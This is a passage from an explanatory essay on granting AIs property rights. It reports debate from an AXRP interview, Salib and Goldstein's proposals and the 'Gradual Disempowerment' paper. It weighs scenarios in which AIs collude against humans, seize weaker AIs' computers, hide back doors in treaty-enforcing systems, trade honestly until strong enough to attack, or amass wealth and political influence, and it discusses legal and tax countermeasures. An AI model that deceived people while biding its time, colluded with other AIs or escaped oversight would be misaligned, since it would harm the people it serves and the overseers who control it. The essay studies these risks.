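Assadi also expects property rights to give companies a better reason to solve alignment, which means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. If an AI could keep its wages, its maker would recover the cost of training only if the AI chose to hand some over. Daniel Filan, the interviewer at AXRP, objected that a company that could train an AI to share its wages could presumably train it to behave well in general, which would make property rights much less important. Assadi replied that the first AIs will probably be easy to align but later ones may drift from their makers' values, and that the property system should be in place before that happens. If alignment turns out to be hard, companies would have less reason to build AIs at all.

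### Could AIs agree to leave people out?

AIs might agree to rob only humans. On the AXRP podcast, Filan suggested that they could do this by distinguishing those who produce something from those who don't. Assadi answered that almost every AI will eventually be among those who don't, so few would want to establish that distinction. Filan also pointed out that the strongest AIs could seize weaker ones' computers and run copies of themselves on them, whereas a human conqueror can't copy himself. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could destroy their computers first, and that the economy might always need small, cheap models for simple jobs.

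AIs may be much better than people at making and keeping agreements. Assadi expects some improvement but doubts that the difficulties will disappear. AIs would still have secrets, and they couldn't easily prove what they would do later, because neural networks are hard to understand even for the systems that run on them. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. He accepts that a single AI far ahead of all the others wouldn't need to reassure anyone. He estimates a 5% to 10% chance of the kind of runaway software progress that might produce such an AI.

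People mostly take what they want from animals, and a superintelligence might see people in the same way. Assadi replies that people don't trade with ants because ants can't understand an offer. Since people can, they could keep trading with AIs at whatever level they understood. For example, Amazon doesn't rob a man selling ice cream on a beach just because he doesn't understand how Amazon is organised.

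On AXRP, Filan objected that if fear of being next worked as Assadi claims, people would stop killing pigs in case AIs later followed their example. Assadi replied that most people have never thought about how future AIs might judge them, while AIs will know that more capable AIs are coming. But Filan guessed that most people who work on AI risk and have thought about this still aren't vegetarians.

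History also has cases of confiscation that stayed within limits. Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed England's monasteries and took their land, a large share of the country's total. He sold much of it to wealthy families, who then had good reason to defend property rights. Other landowners could feel safe because they weren't part of the group being targeted. Assadi himself mentions Tasmania, where British settlers killed or removed the native population and their own property was secure enough afterwards.

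A group can safely rob another if everyone can see where the robbery will stop, and the difference between humans and AIs is about as clear as such a boundary could be. Assadi's best reply is that this boundary need not be the one that matters to AIs. If many kinds of AI join the economy gradually, they will work in mixed organisations and may have closer ties to their human partners than to rival AIs. Denying rights to all AIs would give them a common cause. He accepts that a powerful society of AIs that appeared suddenly, outside the human legal system, would be much more dangerous.

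### Waiting until they are stronger

An AI could also trade honestly for years, save its money, and attack once it was sure of winning. Salib and Goldstein answer that in their model an AI without rights would attack anyway, so at worst rights delay the war. They accept that the delay could make the war worse, because a moderately capable AI might use its income to become so strong that it no longer feared or needed people.

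One proposal is to prevent this with legal duties. AIs would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to upgrade themselves without human oversight, and they might have to record how they used computing power. Because an illegal upgrade may do no immediate harm, the penalty would depend on how much dangerous power it gave the AI. An AI with property could also pay fines, as an A-corp would.

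The claim that rights only delay a war holds only if war was coming anyway. If people could have kept the AI under control for another 20 years, or chosen not to build it, rights would have given it money and legal protection needlessly. Enforcing the proposed duties would also require regulators to detect violations by systems that might be cleverer than they are.

People who expect AIs to outgrow them also have a reason to attack while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein recognise this danger and argue that the profits from trade would give people a reason to wait. But waiting would be foolish if people expected the AIs to destroy them eventually.

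### If the AIs are generous

*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that letting AIs own what they earn would cost people little if the AIs turned out to be aligned, because they could give the money away, and would be a form of insurance if they did not. The paper recommends combining this policy with some controls on AIs.

One argument against AI ownership starts from those same gifts. Suppose a hospital robot wants only to do good, and patients start giving it tips. The robot knows that its judgement is limited, so it gives the money to a charity run by the wisest AIs it can find. Other well-meaning AIs do the same. The charity ends up collecting money from all over the world and spending it on the public good, so paying an AI would be like paying a voluntary tax to a second government that nobody elected.

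Such a government might do its job very well, but people would have given up part of their self-government without deciding to, and might find it hard to get back if they had misjudged the AIs. On this view, AIs should manage money only for human owners, at least until people are very confident in the AIs' values and judgement. A robot with its own money might also leave a hospital to work somewhere poorer, and hospitals wouldn't buy robots that might leave.

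A ban on AIs owning money would be hard to enforce. Someone could found a charity, give it money, and tell its AIs to do whatever good they thought best. The charity could have human directors, and its AIs could have a legal duty to follow the founder's wishes, but those wishes would let the AIs decide how to use the money. A rule against this would be difficult to write without also preventing charities from making ordinary use of AI.

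### How quickly AI's share could grow

AIs with property rights could also end up owning almost everything without a war or a single theft. Let A be the wealth that AIs own and H the wealth that people own. If these grow each year at rates r_A and r_H, then after t years

A_t / H_t = (A₀ / H₀) · ((1 + r_A) / (1 + r_H))^t.

The two are equal when

t = ln(H₀ / A₀) / ln((1 + r_A) / (1 + r_H)).

Suppose AIs start with one part in 500,000. That is about $1 billion, compared with the roughly $500 trillion that people own. The table shows how long it would take them to reach three shares of the total:

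| Growth of AI wealth per year | Growth of human wealth per year | AIs own 1% | AIs own half | AIs own 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 354 years | 545 years | 636 years |
| 20% | 5% | 64 years | 98 years | 115 years |
| 30% | 5% | 40 years | 61 years | 72 years |
| 100% | 5% | 13 years | 20 years | 24 years |
| 100% | 50% | 30 years | 46 years | 53 years |

If AI wealth grows 30% a year and human wealth grows 5%, AIs own less than 1% of all wealth for the first 40 years, then reach 90% in another 32. The starting amount matters much less than the growth rates. If AIs began with $10 billion, they would reach each share only about 11 years sooner.

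These calculations are about imaginary owners. Shares in Warren Buffett's company, Berkshire Hathaway, are famous for returning about 20% a year over six decades. The AI agents that have tried to run real businesses have mostly lost money. Beating the market also gets harder as a fund becomes a larger part of it.

The most important assumption is the gap between the two growth rates. If robot factories could double every year, as in the industrial explosion described earlier, people who owned shares in them could double their money every year too, so the fourth row of the table requires some reason why people mostly miss out. AIs might own the best businesses and refuse to sell shares, or they might earn wages that add quickly to their savings. They might also save a larger share of their income, as in the first row, where both sides earn 5% but people spend half of it and AIs reinvest everything.

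People could lose most of their share of wealth and still become richer. If their wealth grew 5% a year for 61 years, they would have 20 times what they started with. That would buy plenty of factory goods, but once AIs owned 90% of all wealth, they could outbid people for almost any land or energy for sale.

### Taxes, caps and shares

A tax on AIs' returns could slow or stop the growth of their share of wealth. A government would have to take 83% of a 30% return each year to bring it down to 5%, and 95% of a 100% return. Even a 50% tax on the 30% return would delay AIs owning half of everything from year 61 to year 144, not counting what people gained from the revenue. But AIs could move their businesses to countries with lower taxes, as companies already do.

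Governments could also cap how much AIs may own. A cap of 10% on all AIs together would ensure that people kept 90%, but someone would have to decide which AIs had to sell. A limit on each AI would be easier to administer but would fail in the same way as Zucca's small companies, because an AI at the limit could give its next million to a copy of itself.

Requiring people to hold shares might work better. If people owned 20% of every business that AIs controlled, didn't sell their shares, and couldn't be diluted by new ones, their share of total wealth could never fall below 20%, however fast those businesses grew. Assadi suggested a version of this on the AXRP podcast, in which the company that makes an AI keeps a stake in its earnings. That would protect the company's shareholders, but everyone else would need something like a public fund that held shares for all citizens.

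### From wealth to political power

All these measures need a government that still answers to people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could slowly lose influence over government without any AI attacking them or planning to take control.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to take part. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so a government that treats its citizens badly risks strikes, falling revenue and an army that refuses orders. If AIs did the work and companies run by AIs paid most of the taxes, a government would lose much of its reason to keep citizens healthy, educated and content. They compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, where rulers can often ignore the public.

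Wealth would speed this up. Rich companies can pay lobbyists, fund campaigns, buy news outlets and threaten to leave the country. If they used that influence to get lower taxes and weaker rules, they would become richer and could buy more influence. AIs don't need property rights for this to happen, since companies with human owners can do it too. But human owners, unlike an AI owner, need clean air and food, so they might object if their company's lobbying threatened either.

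One reply is that people don't need economic power to keep political power. Most pensioners don't work, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. Norway found oil in 1969 and remained a democracy, with a public fund that saves much of the income for its citizens. These examples show that voters can keep control of great wealth if their institutions are already strong. However, no country has yet had an economy that could run without its voters. Pensioners once worked and have working relatives, and most Norwegians still have jobs and pay taxes.

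Critics also argue that if AIs were reliably loyal to their users, people could use them to notice that they were losing influence and organise against it. An ordinary voter with an excellent AI adviser might have more political influence than voters have now. This objection is serious and implies that the outcome depends heavily on alignment, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about competition. A company whose AI pursued profit without restraint could outgrow one whose AI held back to protect the public, even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

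Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should have political rights. They note that foreign companies can't vote, but most governments still respect their contracts and don't tax them out of existence. An AI that couldn't vote could still spend money on politics, so their proposed ban on buying influence matters even if no AI ever turns violent. The ban would have to cover human-owned companies that lobby for the same things. Legislators could pass it most easily while AIs owned less than 1% of all wealth, but voters might not yet see a need for it.
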